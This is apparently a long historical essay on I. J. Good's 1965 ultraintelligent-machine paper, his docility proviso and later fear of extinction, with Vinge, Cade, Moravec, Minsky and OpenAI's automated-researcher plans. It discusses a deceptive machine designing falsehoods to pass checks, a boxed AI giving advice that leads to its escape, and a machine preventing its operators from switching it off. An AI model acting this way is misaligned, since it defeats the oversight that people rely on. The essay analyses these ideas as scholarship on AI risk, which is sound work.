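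A dishonest machine can study the check. A check that catches nine in ten ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer falsehoods that a very clever machine has designed to pass it. If nine in ten of those falsehoods get through, passing the check raises the chance that the machine is honest only from 60% to 62.5%.

The machine's advice about control would also be harder to check than multiplication. Parts of it may be easy to check. For example, the machine could supply a proof that one circuit can never send a signal to another, and an ordinary computer could check every line, though somebody would still have to decide whether the theorem was the one that mattered. But people most need to know how to train the next machine so that it stays honest when it is much cleverer than they are, and any answer is a prediction about circumstances that have never arisen. They can try the method on weaker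 machines first, but a weaker machine may be behaving well only because its instructor can still punish it.

People might also seal the machine off and let it only answer questions. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that this would fail. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he asks readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over a period of years the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters.

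Vinge's prisoner is particularly awkward for Good because advice is the one thing Good needed from the machine. The masters could sensibly refuse to act on any advice they did not fully understand, but they would then lose most of what a far superior mind could tell them.

The reply therefore works best when the machine is not much cleverer than the people who check its advice. They can then get some help from a machine they only partly trust, and the circle is not vicious. The reply works much less well for the machine Good defined. If people waited for an ultraintelligent machine before asking their first question about control, they would be asking when they were least able to check the answer.

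### Ethics and the off switch

Good later made a similar suggestion about ethics. In a 1982 paper that lukeprog quotes, he asked whether people must solve the problems of philosophy before they can design "an adequate ethical machine". Because those problems were nowhere near solved after 2,500 years, he said that another approach "cannot be ruled out", which was to produce an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve them.

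This is attractive because people might not have to wait another 2,500 years for a theory of ethics. It is also less circular than it looks, because people would need only an honest philosopher, and someone can be honest without a theory of ethics. But the machine would exist, with all its abilities, before anybody knew what an adequate ethical machine was. People would be relying on its docility until it had answered and they had acted on the answer.

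Answers about ethics would also be harder to check than answers about control. A bad method of control will sooner or later let the machine do something its owners tried to prevent, but no experiment will show that the machine is wrong if it concludes that happiness matters more than freedom. People could weigh its arguments, as they weigh one another's, but doing so has not settled the question among themselves. A much better philosopher might find arguments that convinced everybody, but a much better persuader could also convince everybody, whether or not the conclusions were true.

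People would have less need of the machine's advice on how to control it if they could always switch it off. In a 1951 passage quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that even then the human species would feel greatly humbled. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, answered that a machine cleverer than its operators could stop them from turning it off, so its motivation matters most.

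If an ultraintelligent machine could stop people from switching it off, an off switch would be most reliable on a machine that doesn't mind being switched off, and such a machine is already docile in the way that matters. A switch would still be useful on less intelligent machines, which might want to stop their operators but not know how.

### OpenAI's plan for help with alignment

OpenAI now intends to use AI for some of the help that Good had in mind. In *Built for broad benefit*, its chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), make an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals. They think that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, working with its own researchers. They regard alignment as a hard research problem and write that, to make enough progress on it, "we believe we will need AIs to iterate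 alongside us". The AIs would help the researchers test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives.

Like Good, they expect people to need help from machines to control machines. But OpenAI's machine would work through the problem with people so that they could check each step, whereas Good's would give them the answer. OpenAI's machine also would not have to be ultraintelligent at the start. According to Fortune (2026), the company announced in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Such a system needs only modest docility, because a supervisor sets its tasks and reads its results, so it is close to the most favourable case for the reply.

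The next stage will be harder. Fortune describes the planned AI researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. Altman and Pachocki want it to remain "steerable" and accountable. But they also want AI to help work out how to keep such a system steerable, so the company has to solve some of that problem first.

Checking will also take up more of the researchers' time. Fortune reports that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Suppose a person needs two hours to check what an agent produces in one workday. Checking 3.1 workdays of output would take 6.2 hours, leaving less than two hours of an eight-hour day for anything else. At four agent-workdays per human workday, the researchers would do nothing but check. The two-hour figure is a guess, but for any fixed checking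 time there is a ratio beyond which people can't keep up. OpenAI could use other AIs as checkers, but it would then need a reason to trust them.

Altman and Pachocki also want an international organisation that would help the world coordinate and slow the development of the most advanced AI when necessary, so that safety and alignment can keep pace. In his proviso, Good states what must be true of the machine, but not what people should do if they build one and find it is not docile enough.

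### How the proviso gets lost

Other sources besides Yudkowsky and MacTutor end Good's sentence too early. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, which published Yudkowsky's report, has a full stop after "need ever make". So do an online page of quotations from Good and *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The essay then calls Good's vision "quite plausible", and so endorses a stronger claim than the one Good made in that paragraph. Barrat also cuts the sentence short at first, but he marks the gap with an ellipsis and soon restores the missing words in italics.

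Most of these writers quote the paragraph because they are interested in the intelligence explosion, which does not depend on the proviso, so omitting it does not weaken their arguments. But because they end the quotation with a full stop, readers cannot tell from it that anything is missing, and Good appears to promise that people will never have to invent anything again, whatever the machine is like.

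People who quote Good without the condition have some excuse, since he left it out of his conclusion. Vinge quoted that conclusion along with the earlier paragraph that includes the condition. He did not think the condition went far enough, and complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea.

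## The claim that human survival depended on building it early

Good's paper begins with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In the next sentence, Good turned to how people might design the machine, without first explaining what threatened human survival or why the machine had to come early. According to Barrat, people who quote Good usually leave out the opening sentence, as well as the docility proviso.

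Good began with an unusual worry, that people might perish because they had not built the machine. In the Fortune article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) described the computer as reviving the opposite fear, an ancient one, that people's own devices would destroy them, as in the stories of Frankenstein and the sorcerer's apprentice.

### What Good wrote and what others have added

Good hints at his reasons twice in the paper. He valued the machine at a megakeynes because it offered a chance of indefinite human survival. He also wrote that the machines might be able to solve the social problems they cause, as well as those "created by microbes and men". "Microbes" presumably refers to disease, and "men" could refer to war, but also to pollution or bad government. Good added that these remarks seemed to him "very real and urgent", but saying that a machine might solve our problems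 is a much weaker claim than saying that our survival depends on it.

Barrat writes that Good thought people faced so many complex problems, among them the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, that only better thinking could save them. He also sees a link with Bletchley Park, where computing machines had helped to defeat a mortal threat, though he admits that the link to the intelligence explosion is not direct. This is plausible, but the examples are Barrat's, not Good's. Barrat also mentions the assassination of President Kennedy in November 1963 as background, but Good had finished his first draft seven months earlier.

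The best evidence that Good was thinking of war is a note he wrote about himself in 1998, which Barrat quotes. By then he suspected that the machine would bring extinction instead of survival, and he described the 1965 paper's opening sentence as his words "during the Cold War". He wrote this more than thirty years later, and the phrase tells us more about when he wrote the sentence than why. Still, he probably would not have mentioned the Cold War if he had been thinking mainly of a danger such as smallpox.

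The dates fit this reading. Good gave the first of the two talks on which the paper was based in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. He finished the draft the following April while working for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit adviser to the US Department of Defense. He had not made the survival claim when he described the intelligence explosion in 1959, so he may well have arrived at it in the years between.

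No known writing by Good shows that the Cuban missile crisis prompted the sentence. He gave only the month of his talk, so he may have spoken before Kennedy told the public about the missiles on 22 October. The Cold War had also provided plenty of other reasons for alarm by then.

### What the claim assumes

Read literally, Good's sentence means that the machine is necessary for human survival, but people may still not survive once they have it. A patient's life can likewise depend on an operation that kills most people who have it. On this reading, the sentence is consistent with Good's admission that it is uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

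Lukasiewicz was more cautious in *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), which lukeprog quotes. He wrote that human survival "may depend" on building the machine early, or that the machine may instead take over and make the human race redundant.

Good evidently meant his sentence as a reason to build the machine soon. As an argument for doing so, it needs four premises:

1. People face dangers that they probably cannot survive using only their own intelligence.
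2. An ultraintelligent machine could remove these dangers.
3. Delay is costly, because the dangers may strike before the machine is ready.
4. The machine will be docile.

The first premise is a very strong claim if "survival" means the survival of the species. A nuclear war in 1962 could have killed hundreds of millions of people without killing everyone. People also got through the Cuban missile crisis without an ultraintelligent machine, though perhaps partly by luck.

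The second premise is more convincing for disease than for war. People die of infections largely because nobody knows how to cure them, and a machine far better at science could find cures. But wars seldom start because nobody can think of a way to avoid them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments could both see that neither should fire first, but neither could be sure the other wouldn't. A machine might devise an excellent way to verify disarmament, but the Soviet government would want to know who had built the machine before trusting its method.

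That affects the fourth premise too. Good required the machine to be docile enough to tell "us" how to control it, but during the Cold War either side might have owned it. A machine perfectly docile towards one side might have helped that side win a nuclear war, or frightened the other into starting one before the machine was finished. For the human race to be safer, the owners would have to use the machine to protect everybody, and their rivals would have to believe that they would.

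### How likely must docility be?

To see how the premises combine, suppose that people without the machine run a 1% risk of ruin every year. Suppose also that they could build it today, that a docile machine would end the danger at once, and that any other machine would ruin them.

If people face a 1% risk of extinction each year and never build the machine, their chance of surviving the next fifty years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If they build it today, their chance is the chance that the machine is docile. Building it today is therefore better than never building it only if the machine is more than about 61% likely to be docile.

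At a yearly risk of 0.1%, people have about a 95% chance of surviving the fifty years on their own, so the machine would have to be more than 95% likely to be docile to be worth building. At 5% a year, their chance is less than 8%, so a machine with an 8% chance of being docile would be worth building even though it would probably ruin them. Taken literally, Good's word "depends" means that people have no chance without the machine, in which case any chance of docility, however small, would be worth taking.

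The choice of fifty years matters because even a small yearly risk adds up over longer periods. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving falls to about 61% over 500 years and to less than 1% over 5,000. Any constant risk makes ruin almost certain eventually, so in that sense survival does depend on somebody finding a way to reduce the risk. But people who can expect to last for centuries have no need to hurry. Over a long horizon, a small yearly risk therefore supports Good's claim that survival depends on the machine but undermines his claim that it must be built early, and only a large yearly risk supports both.

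The example also favors building the machine because it leaves out the new dangers that even a docile one might bring. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. It lists new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI among the likely results, along with opportunities to make better collective decisions. If such dangers brought a 10% chance of ruin even with a docile machine, docility would have to be more than 67% likely, instead of 61%, to justify building it at a yearly risk of 1%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, building it would be a mistake even if it were certain to be docile, because people's chance of survival would fall from 95% to 90%.

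### When it pays to wait

People could delay building the machine for some years while they learn how to make it docile, if they accept the ordinary risks in the meantime.

If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, humans have about a 90% chance of surviving a ten-year wait. If a machine built today would have a 60% chance of being docile, waiting is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 66%. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, waiting only has to raise it above 60.6%. At 5%, even a guarantee of docility after ten years would not quite make up for the risk of waiting.

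More generally, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it increases the chance of docility by a proportion at least slightly larger than the yearly risk. The best time to build is when research on docility becomes too slow to meet this condition. In the table, the chance that the machine is not docile starts at 40% and falls each year by a twentieth of its current value, to 38% after one year and 36.1% after two. Building at once gives a 60% chance of survival in every row.

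| Yearly risk without the machine | Best time to wait | Chance of survival with that wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 59 years | 92% |
| 1% | 17 years | 70% |
| 2% | 7 years | 63% |
| 5% | None | 60% |

People can also wait too long. If the risk is 1% a year, waiting fifty years gives them about a 59% chance of survival, slightly lower than if they had built the machine at once.

Building an ultraintelligent machine early makes sense if the other dangers to human survival are severe, or if people have nearly stopped learning how to make machines docile. To support his opening sentence, Good did not estimate how severe those dangers were or how quickly people were learning. There was very little research on docility in 1965, so a few years of it might have helped a great deal. In 1959, Good had hoped for a longer transition.

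People have survived the sixty-one years since 1965 without an ultraintelligent machine, which provides a crude test of the claim. If the yearly risk of ruin had been 5%, their chance of surviving this long would have been about 4%. At 1% it would have been 54%, and at 0.1% it would have been 94%. Their survival is therefore strong evidence against a risk of 5%, but it favours 0.1% over 1% by less than two to one. The test is also harder to interpret if ruin means extinction, because nobody would be here to record that outcome. If Good believed that people would not outlast the century without the machine, he was wrong, but he may still have been right that the danger was serious.

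### Cade's rival nations

The example treats humanity as a single cautious decision-maker. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom lukeprog quotes at length, argued that rivalry between nations would decide the matter instead.

Cade expected political leaders to realise slowly that machines with superhuman intelligence were possible. Building one would take a major national effort, and a country that had made that effort would want to use the machine as fully as it could, including for major decisions of national policy. The government would then face what he called an "awful dilemma". If it restricted the machine's information, the machine would make worse political and economic decisions, but if it gave the machine everything, it would in effect surrender control of the country.

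Cade thought that a major nation led by such an intelligence would quickly dominate the world. He thought this guaranteed that somebody would build one, if not in the West then in a country more used to dictatorship. The other major nations would then have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to a country that had already done so. He expected the process to end with a single authority ruling the Earth.

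This argument also concerns survival, but of each nation's independence rather than of the species. Cade's nations have a reason to build the machine early even if the human race would do better to wait. Suppose two rivals know that ten years of research would raise the chance of docility from 60% to 80%. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, waiting gives everyone about a 72% chance of survival, compared with 60% if somebody builds the machine now. But if only one country waits, it faces the 60% chance anyway, and even if the machine is docile, that country has to live under its rival's machine. Both will therefore hurry unless each trusts the other to wait.

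The dilemma over information is less convincing. A government could tell the machine everything and still treat its answers as advice, as governments do with human experts. Cade could reply that a government that stopped to consider each recommendation would lose to one that obeyed at once. That may be true of a missile attack, but less obviously of economic policy, where a country seldom loses its independence by taking a few weeks to think. Obeying at once also leaves a government no chance to notice the machine's mistakes before acting on them.

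Cade also went too far in saying the advantage would "guarantee" that somebody builds the machine. Countries can sometimes agree not to build things, especially when they can check on each other. The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, would welcome a decision to keep postponing such machines until people could guarantee their safety. But he thinks the logic of arms races will be hard to resist, and that history gives little reason to count on such restraint. He also doubts that anyone will ever be able to guarantee in advance that the machines will be stable and obedient. If he is right, waiting for a guarantee means waiting forever, whereas the people in the invented example wait only until the odds stop improving quickly enough.

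The same rivalry appears in *Colossus*, a novel Dennis Feltham Jones published in the same year as Cade's argument. In lukeprog's summary, the United States and the Soviet Union race to develop superintelligent computers, and one of the computers improves itself until it can take control of the planet. The codebreaking computer Good had used during the war was also called Colossus, presumably by coincidence, since that machine was still secret.

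Cade's single world authority would at least end wars between nations. If Good mainly feared nuclear war, even a machine that was not docile might save people from it by taking over the world. They would survive as the machine's subjects for as long as it had some reason to keep them.

### Moravec's longer view

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar claim about survival in *Mind Children* (1988), and unlike Good he gave reasons for it. In the passage lukeprog quotes, he concedes that intelligent machines threaten our existence, since machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in any competition with them. But he argues that "we have very little choice" about rushing to build them if our culture is to remain viable.

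Moravec's reason is that sooner or later something terrible will happen. An unstoppable, deadly virus may evolve, a large asteroid may hit the Earth, or the sun will expand. A bigger, more diverse and more competent culture can better detect and handle such dangers, and larger disasters are rarer. He concluded that a culture that grows fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever".

This may sound like wishful thinking, but the mathematics is sound. If a culture faces a 10% risk of destruction every century, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries and a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty, and its chance of lasting for ever is zero. Now suppose that growth halves the risk each century, so that it is 10% in the first, 5% in the second and 2.5% in the third. The chance of lasting for ever is then

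0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which comes to about 81%. The risk never disappears, but it shrinks so fast that all the later centuries together add little to it. The speed is essential. If the risk is 10% divided by the number of the century (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), it also keeps falling, but the chance of surviving for ever is still zero.

Moravec's argument gives a clear meaning to Good's hope that humanity might survive indefinitely. It also explains, without naming a particular danger, why a more intelligent civilisation might be safer. It gives less reason to build the machines early, because most of his disasters are extremely unlikely in any one century. The sun will not expand for billions of years. If an asteroid large enough to destroy civilisation arrives once in a hundred million years on average, postponing the machines for a thousand years adds a risk of about one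 in 100,000. That delay would be worth accepting if it made the machines even slightly more likely to be safe. The virus is a better reason to hurry, since it could evolve at any time.

Moravec also wrote of the survival of "our culture", whereas Good wrote of the survival of man. Machines that inherited human science and literature might preserve the culture after the last person had died. Anyone who counts that as survival has much less need for the machine to be docile. Good meant the survival of human beings, so his argument for building the machine early is only as strong as the reasons for thinking it would leave them alive.

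## Good's later fear of human extinction

In 1998, in his early eighties, Good wrote that the opening sentence of his 1965 paper should perhaps be about human extinction instead of human survival. Barrat, who published the remark, calls it a U-turn. But Good had been writing about the danger since 1959, so it is unclear what he had changed his mind about, or how much.

### The 1970 paper

In 1970, Good published "Some future social repercussions of computers" in the first issue of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*. He sorted computers into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. The historian Ceruzzi (2022) recalled that the series leads up to a machine that spontaneously says "Cogito ergo sum" (I think, therefore I am) and shortly afterwards "I am that I am", God's words to Moses in the Book of Exodus.

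Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but he now argued that people should prepare for it even if it was unlikely to come soon. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad" that it was not too early to consider it. He raised the subject mainly because he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he called for an association to study them. He had earlier named 1980 as when joint work by people and computers would start to attract large grants, so the discussion he hoped for would have finished before anyone had the money to build the machine.

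Good's argument for an association is better than his 1965 argument for spending money on the machine, because it works even if the machine is as likely to do harm as good. Suppose the machine has only a 5% chance of being built soon, and is equally likely to be worth plus or minus one megakeynes. The expected value of building it is then zero. But if an association raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, the expected gain would be 5% of 0.02 megakeynes, or a thousand times the value of Keynes. That is £100 trillion, which is absurd, but an association would cost little. Even if the estimate were a million times too high, it would still justify spending up to £100 million on one.

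In 1970, Good also brought up a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized international cooperation. The name presumably plays on "push-button war", a phrase for war fought with missiles.

Historians of computing remember the paper instead for a paragraph on a wartime codebreaking machine. *The road to uncovering a wartime Colossus* (Ward, 2013) reports that Good described the machine as "classified, electronic" and equipped with 1,000 valves. This was Colossus, though Good did not name it. The historian Brian Randell quoted the paragraph in a 1972 article on the origins of digital computers. In a reply to Ceruzzi, Randell said that another codebreaker, Donald Michie, had probably told him about the paper, since he did not normally browse journals of environmental studies. It is unlikely that many AI researchers browsed such journals either.

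Some of the discussion Good wanted took place. Ten researchers met in Italy in 1972 to talk about the social implications of machine intelligence, but according to Powell's *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, they put off acting on the risks they predicted.

### A world of unconscious machines

In 1965, Good wrote only that the human race might become "redundant". In 1970 he imagined people becoming "redundant and ultimately extinct" after the machines took over. The machines' society would continue in a complex and interesting way but would apparently be pointless, because nobody would be there to be interested. If machines cannot be conscious, he wrote, there would be "only a zombie world".

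He then compared this zombie world with human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He thought such societies had negative utility, meaning they contained more bad than good. Good therefore preferred the zombie world, which would have a utility of zero because nobody in it would enjoy or suffer anything.

In a hypothetical society of 100 people, suppose that 95 have lives worth −2 each and five have lives worth +10 each. The total is −190 + 50, or −140, which is worse than the zombie world's zero. If all 100 had modestly pleasant lives worth +1 each, the total would be +100, which is better than the zombie world. Good's ranking therefore puts a decent human society first, the zombie world second and a miserable human society last.

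Good said that a miserable society's utility was negative "while in the condition described". Conditions can improve, and he did not conclude that such a society ought to be replaced by machines. If the society in the example scores −140 a year for a century and then +100 a year for a thousand years, its total is +86,000. Replacing it with zombies at the start would prevent the century of misery, but also the thousand years of happiness.

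In his ranking, Good assumed that one person's pleasure can be weighed against another's misery, and that a miserable life is worth less than nothing. But most people in wretched conditions want to go on living, which is some evidence that their lives are worth more to them than he supposed. His value of zero for the zombie world also leaves out how that world comes about. If the last people starve or die in a war with the machines, their suffering lowers its value.

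The ranking also depends on the machines being unconscious. If they can feel, their society might be worth far more than any human society, or be far more miserable. Good had not settled whether machines can feel, though he had published a chapter on the question in 1962, "The mind-body problem, or could an android feel pain?" Saying "I think, therefore I am" would not prove that a machine was conscious, because an unconscious machine could produce the same words.

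If a world of unconscious machines has zero value, human extinction is bad mainly because of the good lives that people would otherwise have had. Someone who expected the human future to be miserable could accept Good's ranking and not be very alarmed by extinction. Good was alarmed enough to ask for safeguards, so he presumably expected a better future than that.

### The note of 1998

The IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998 for his wartime work at Bletchley Park and his early work on Colossus and the Manchester Mark I. According to Barrat, Good had to supply a biography as part of his acceptance speech. He submitted one written playfully in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony.

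In the biography, Good quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, that human survival depends on building the machine early. He explained that he wrote this during the Cold War and "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and added that "we are lemmings". He also repeated the paper's line that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image".

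A *deus ex machina* is a god who arrives by stage machinery to rescue the characters in a play. In 1965 the line followed a remark about design principles, so it probably meant that people would model the first machine on the human brain. It sounds more sinister next to a remark about lemmings, as if the machine would inherit human faults. But Good introduced it only with "He said also", and he may have repeated it just because he liked it.

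Barrat got the biography from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant since 1980. He visited her in Blacksburg, Virginia, after Good's death in 2009 and asked whether Good had ever discussed the intelligence explosion. She said Good had changed his mind about it, but she needed some time to remember the occasion. On Barrat's last day in town, she gave him a copy of the biography with some other papers.

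Nobody seems to have published the whole biography, so the only evidence is the few sentences Barrat quotes and Pendleton's memory. These are not really independent, because the occasion she eventually remembered was the award. Barrat was also writing a book about the danger of intelligent machines, and was pleased to find that Good agreed with him. He gets other details of Good's life wrong, such as placing him in Hut 18 at Bletchley instead of Hut 8 and dating Good's evaluation of the perceptron to 1960 instead of 1958–59.

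Even so, the note is very probably genuine. Both quotations from the 1965 paper are accurate, the humour is like Good's, and neither Pendleton nor Barrat had much reason to invent it. Barrat guesses that only Pendleton knew the biography existed, but if Good submitted it, the society should also have received a copy, which could confirm the wording if it survives.

The IEEE Computer Society's online profile of Good mentions neither extinction nor the 1965 paper. This is weak evidence against the note, because the society probably took the text from an older list of his achievements. Apart from the award itself, the latest date in the profile is November 1990.

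It is harder to tell how seriously Good meant the remark, but he probably did mean it. The award had nothing to do with ultraintelligent machines. Good raised the subject himself, in a text he had reason to think an audience would hear, to correct a sentence he had written more than thirty years earlier. However, he used the cautious word "suspects" and gave only a brief reason. He also liked to publish what he called "partly-baked ideas", and Banks notes that a column Good edited for the *Mensa Bulletin* collected about 800 of them.

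Good's December 1993 interview with Banks is weak evidence of when his view changed. He described the 1965 paper as a work on neural networks and mentioned no danger, but Banks had not asked about danger, and Good spent only a few sentences on the paper. If there was a 50% chance that he already feared extinction, and a one-in-five chance that he would have mentioned it if he did, his silence lowers the probability that he feared it only to about 44%.

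### Did he change his mind?

The worst outcome Good described in 1998 was almost the same as in 1959, but his account of what would determine whether it happened had changed more.

| Year | Worst outcome he named | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | The extermination of the human race | How the machines handled the problem, and so what aims people gave them |
| 1965 | The human race becomes redundant | Presumably whether the machine was docile |
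| 1970 | People become redundant and finally extinct | The machine's motivation, and whether people worked out safeguards in time |
| 1998 | The machines take over and people become extinct | International competition, which people could not overcome |

Until 1970, Good treated disaster as one of two possibilities and thought that people could do something about it. In 1982 he was still willing to consider building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it about ethics afterwards, which suggests that he did not yet expect it to cause extinction. By 1998 he thought disaster was the more likely result. "U-turn" is therefore a fair description of the change in his expectations, but it is misleading if it implies that he had only just noticed the danger.

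Good may have gone from expecting survival to expecting extinction because he lost confidence in governments, without changing his opinion of the machines. Suppose he thought that a machine built carefully would have an 80% chance of being docile, and a machine built in a race only 20%. If he was 90% sure that nations would build carefully instead of racing, the overall chance of a docile machine, and so of survival, would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. If he later became only 20% sure that they would build carefully, the overall chance would fall to 32%.

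This explanation fits the evidence best, since international competition is the only reason he gave. It also fits the 1970 paper, where both the association and press-button peace depend on people being able to act together in time. But his confidence in them may never have been as high as 90%. He did not discuss rivalry between nations when he made the survival claim in 1965, and he may not have thought about it much.

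His remark about lemmings suggests a slightly different explanation. Lemmings are popularly but wrongly believed to follow one another over cliffs because they don't know any better. Governments in an arms race may understand the danger and still have a reason to continue, because stopping alone would leave them vulnerable to their rivals. A warning might be enough to save lemmings, but governments would also need an agreement they could trust. Good had asked for discussion and cooperation in 1970, and he may have concluded by 1998 that neither would come in time.

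The end of the Cold War may also have played a part. Good told Banks that he left Manchester for government service partly because the Cold War "was heating up" and he thought he could do more good in government. By 1998 the Soviet Union had been gone for seven years, and a nuclear war probably seemed less likely. In the earlier example about building the machine at once or never, docility had to be more than 61% likely to justify building it at a yearly risk of 1%, but more than 95% likely at 0.1%. Someone who thought docility was 80% likely would therefore have wanted the machine during the Cold War but not afterwards.

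That would explain why Good no longer thought survival depended on the machine. It would not explain why he expected extinction, since someone who is 80% confident that the machine will be docile expects people to survive. It also doesn't fit well with his blaming international competition just after the Cold War had ended. He presumably thought nations would go on competing for wealth and power even without the Soviet Union.

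### What he kept of the 1965 argument

With "extinction" in place of "survival", Good's sentence becomes "The extinction of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Read as strictly as the original, it means that people will die out only if somebody builds the machine early, so building it later or never would save them. Good probably meant simply that building it early would lead to extinction. On either reading, he no longer claimed that human survival depended on building the machine early.

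He had also given up hope that the machine would be docile, and the survival claim is a reason to build the machine only if it will be docile. But he did not contradict the docility proviso, because someone who expects the machine not to be docile can still agree that a docile one would be the last invention people need to make.

Nothing in the sentences Barrat quotes suggests that Good had stopped believing in the intelligence explosion, though Pendleton described the change that way. Good evidently still thought that somebody would build very capable machines, since he expected machines to take over. He may even have kept the survival claim's premise that people cannot solve their problems with their own intelligence alone. If people are like lemmings, they need better judgment than they have, and that need was a good part of the reason for wanting the machine.

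Good's new argument, that international competition makes the machines more dangerous, holds only if making a machine docile takes extra time or money, or makes it less useful. Otherwise, rival nations would have no reason to leave docility out. Suppose that docility takes an extra two years and the leading country is only one year ahead. That country can then make its machine docile only by letting its rival finish first. Good did not say how large he thought these drawbacks would be.

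He also needed a reason to think that machines in control would let people die out. He was surer of the take-over, which he wrote that people "cannot prevent", than of extinction, which he only suspected. Machines might rule people without getting rid of them, either through indifference or because someone had managed to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he had described people becoming redundant and then extinct, but people can survive being redundant. Retired people no longer work, and they live on because others are willing to provide for them or because they own something. Whether people could live on in the same way under the machines would depend on the machines' aims.

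## Writers and researchers who shared the conclusion, 1966 to 1979

Marvin Minsky, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT and one of the founders of AI research, came to much the same conclusion as Good in the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. He too expected machines to improve themselves until they surpassed people. He thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop", or that people would always be able to compete with them "in wit and wisdom".

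### Minsky's self-improving programs

Good began with a machine that designs another machine, whereas Minsky began with a program that improves itself. In a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*, Minsky wrote that such a program needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it finds one. Given a model of its own workings, it could treat self-improvement as one more problem to solve, and he saw no inherent reason why a machine couldn't do this. The programs of 1966 were "not quite smart enough", since they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people write programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, he predicted, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

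The limit he described resembles von Neumann's critical size, below which automata can build only simpler automata. It is also much easier to reach than the level in Good's definition, because Minsky's program only has to improve programs as complicated as itself, without surpassing anyone at poetry or physics. Good's machine is by definition a better designer than the people who built it, but Minsky's program might improve itself and still be a worse programmer than the people who wrote it, who would have made the same improvements sooner. Its improvement would be rapid only if it caught up with them or worked much faster.

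Good's argument depends heavily on a machine's ability to recognise an improvement, which he did not mention. Suppose a program tries 1,000 changes to itself, of which 50 would help. It tests each change, and the test passes 90% of the helpful ones and 10% of the rest. The program then adopts 45 good changes and 95 bad ones, so about two-thirds of the changes it adopts are useless or harmful. If the test passed only 1% of the unhelpful ones, more than four-fifths of the adopted changes would be good. A chess program can get a fairly strict test by playing the new version against the old one. General intelligence has no such simple contest, and a program that could test only its chess might not improve at anything else.

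Good held that people must understand more about the brain, or about thought, before they could design the machine, whereas Minsky thought the program had to understand itself. That would be difficult for a machine like Good's, because its network would be vast and partly random. Nobody would have a list of what the connections did, and the machine might not have one either, though it could still design a successor on a more orderly principle. As a program changes, its model of itself also goes out of date. Minsky expected the machine to improve the model along with everything else. If the model fell behind, the improvement would slow down or stop.

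The reprinted parts of Minsky's article do not mention Good, and Minsky may well have arrived at the idea by himself. These parts describe the intelligence explosion, though not under that name, but do not include the last-invention claim or the survival claim. In place of the docility proviso, Minsky left open whether people could keep some sort of control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to", whereas Good had taken for granted that people would want control.

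### The forecast in *Life*

In 1970 Minsky apparently expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being between 1973 and 1978. Darrach (1970), in the *Life* magazine article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, quoted him as saying it would take three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later.

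Minsky may not have said exactly this. According to American Heritage (2001), he had predicted in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", a much slower timetable. Darrach was also a careless reporter. He called Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelled the name of Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute robot that his article was mainly about. He described it rolling down a corridor at about four miles an hour, fast enough to cover a kilometre in less than ten minutes. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, think it probably travelled less than a kilometre in its whole working life. Peter Hart, who helped to build it, writes there that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit".

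American Heritage, however, reports that Minsky added that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". If he said that in 1967, the ten years ended in 1977, within Darrach's range. But Darrach's article contains a very similar line, in which Minsky says computers might decide to keep people as pets "if we're lucky", and one quotation may be a garbled version of the other.

Darrach also asked other researchers about the forecast. Many thought it somewhat wishful, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply, but he reported that all of them expected such a machine. No one had built it by 1978 or 1985. In 1982 Minsky called AI one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

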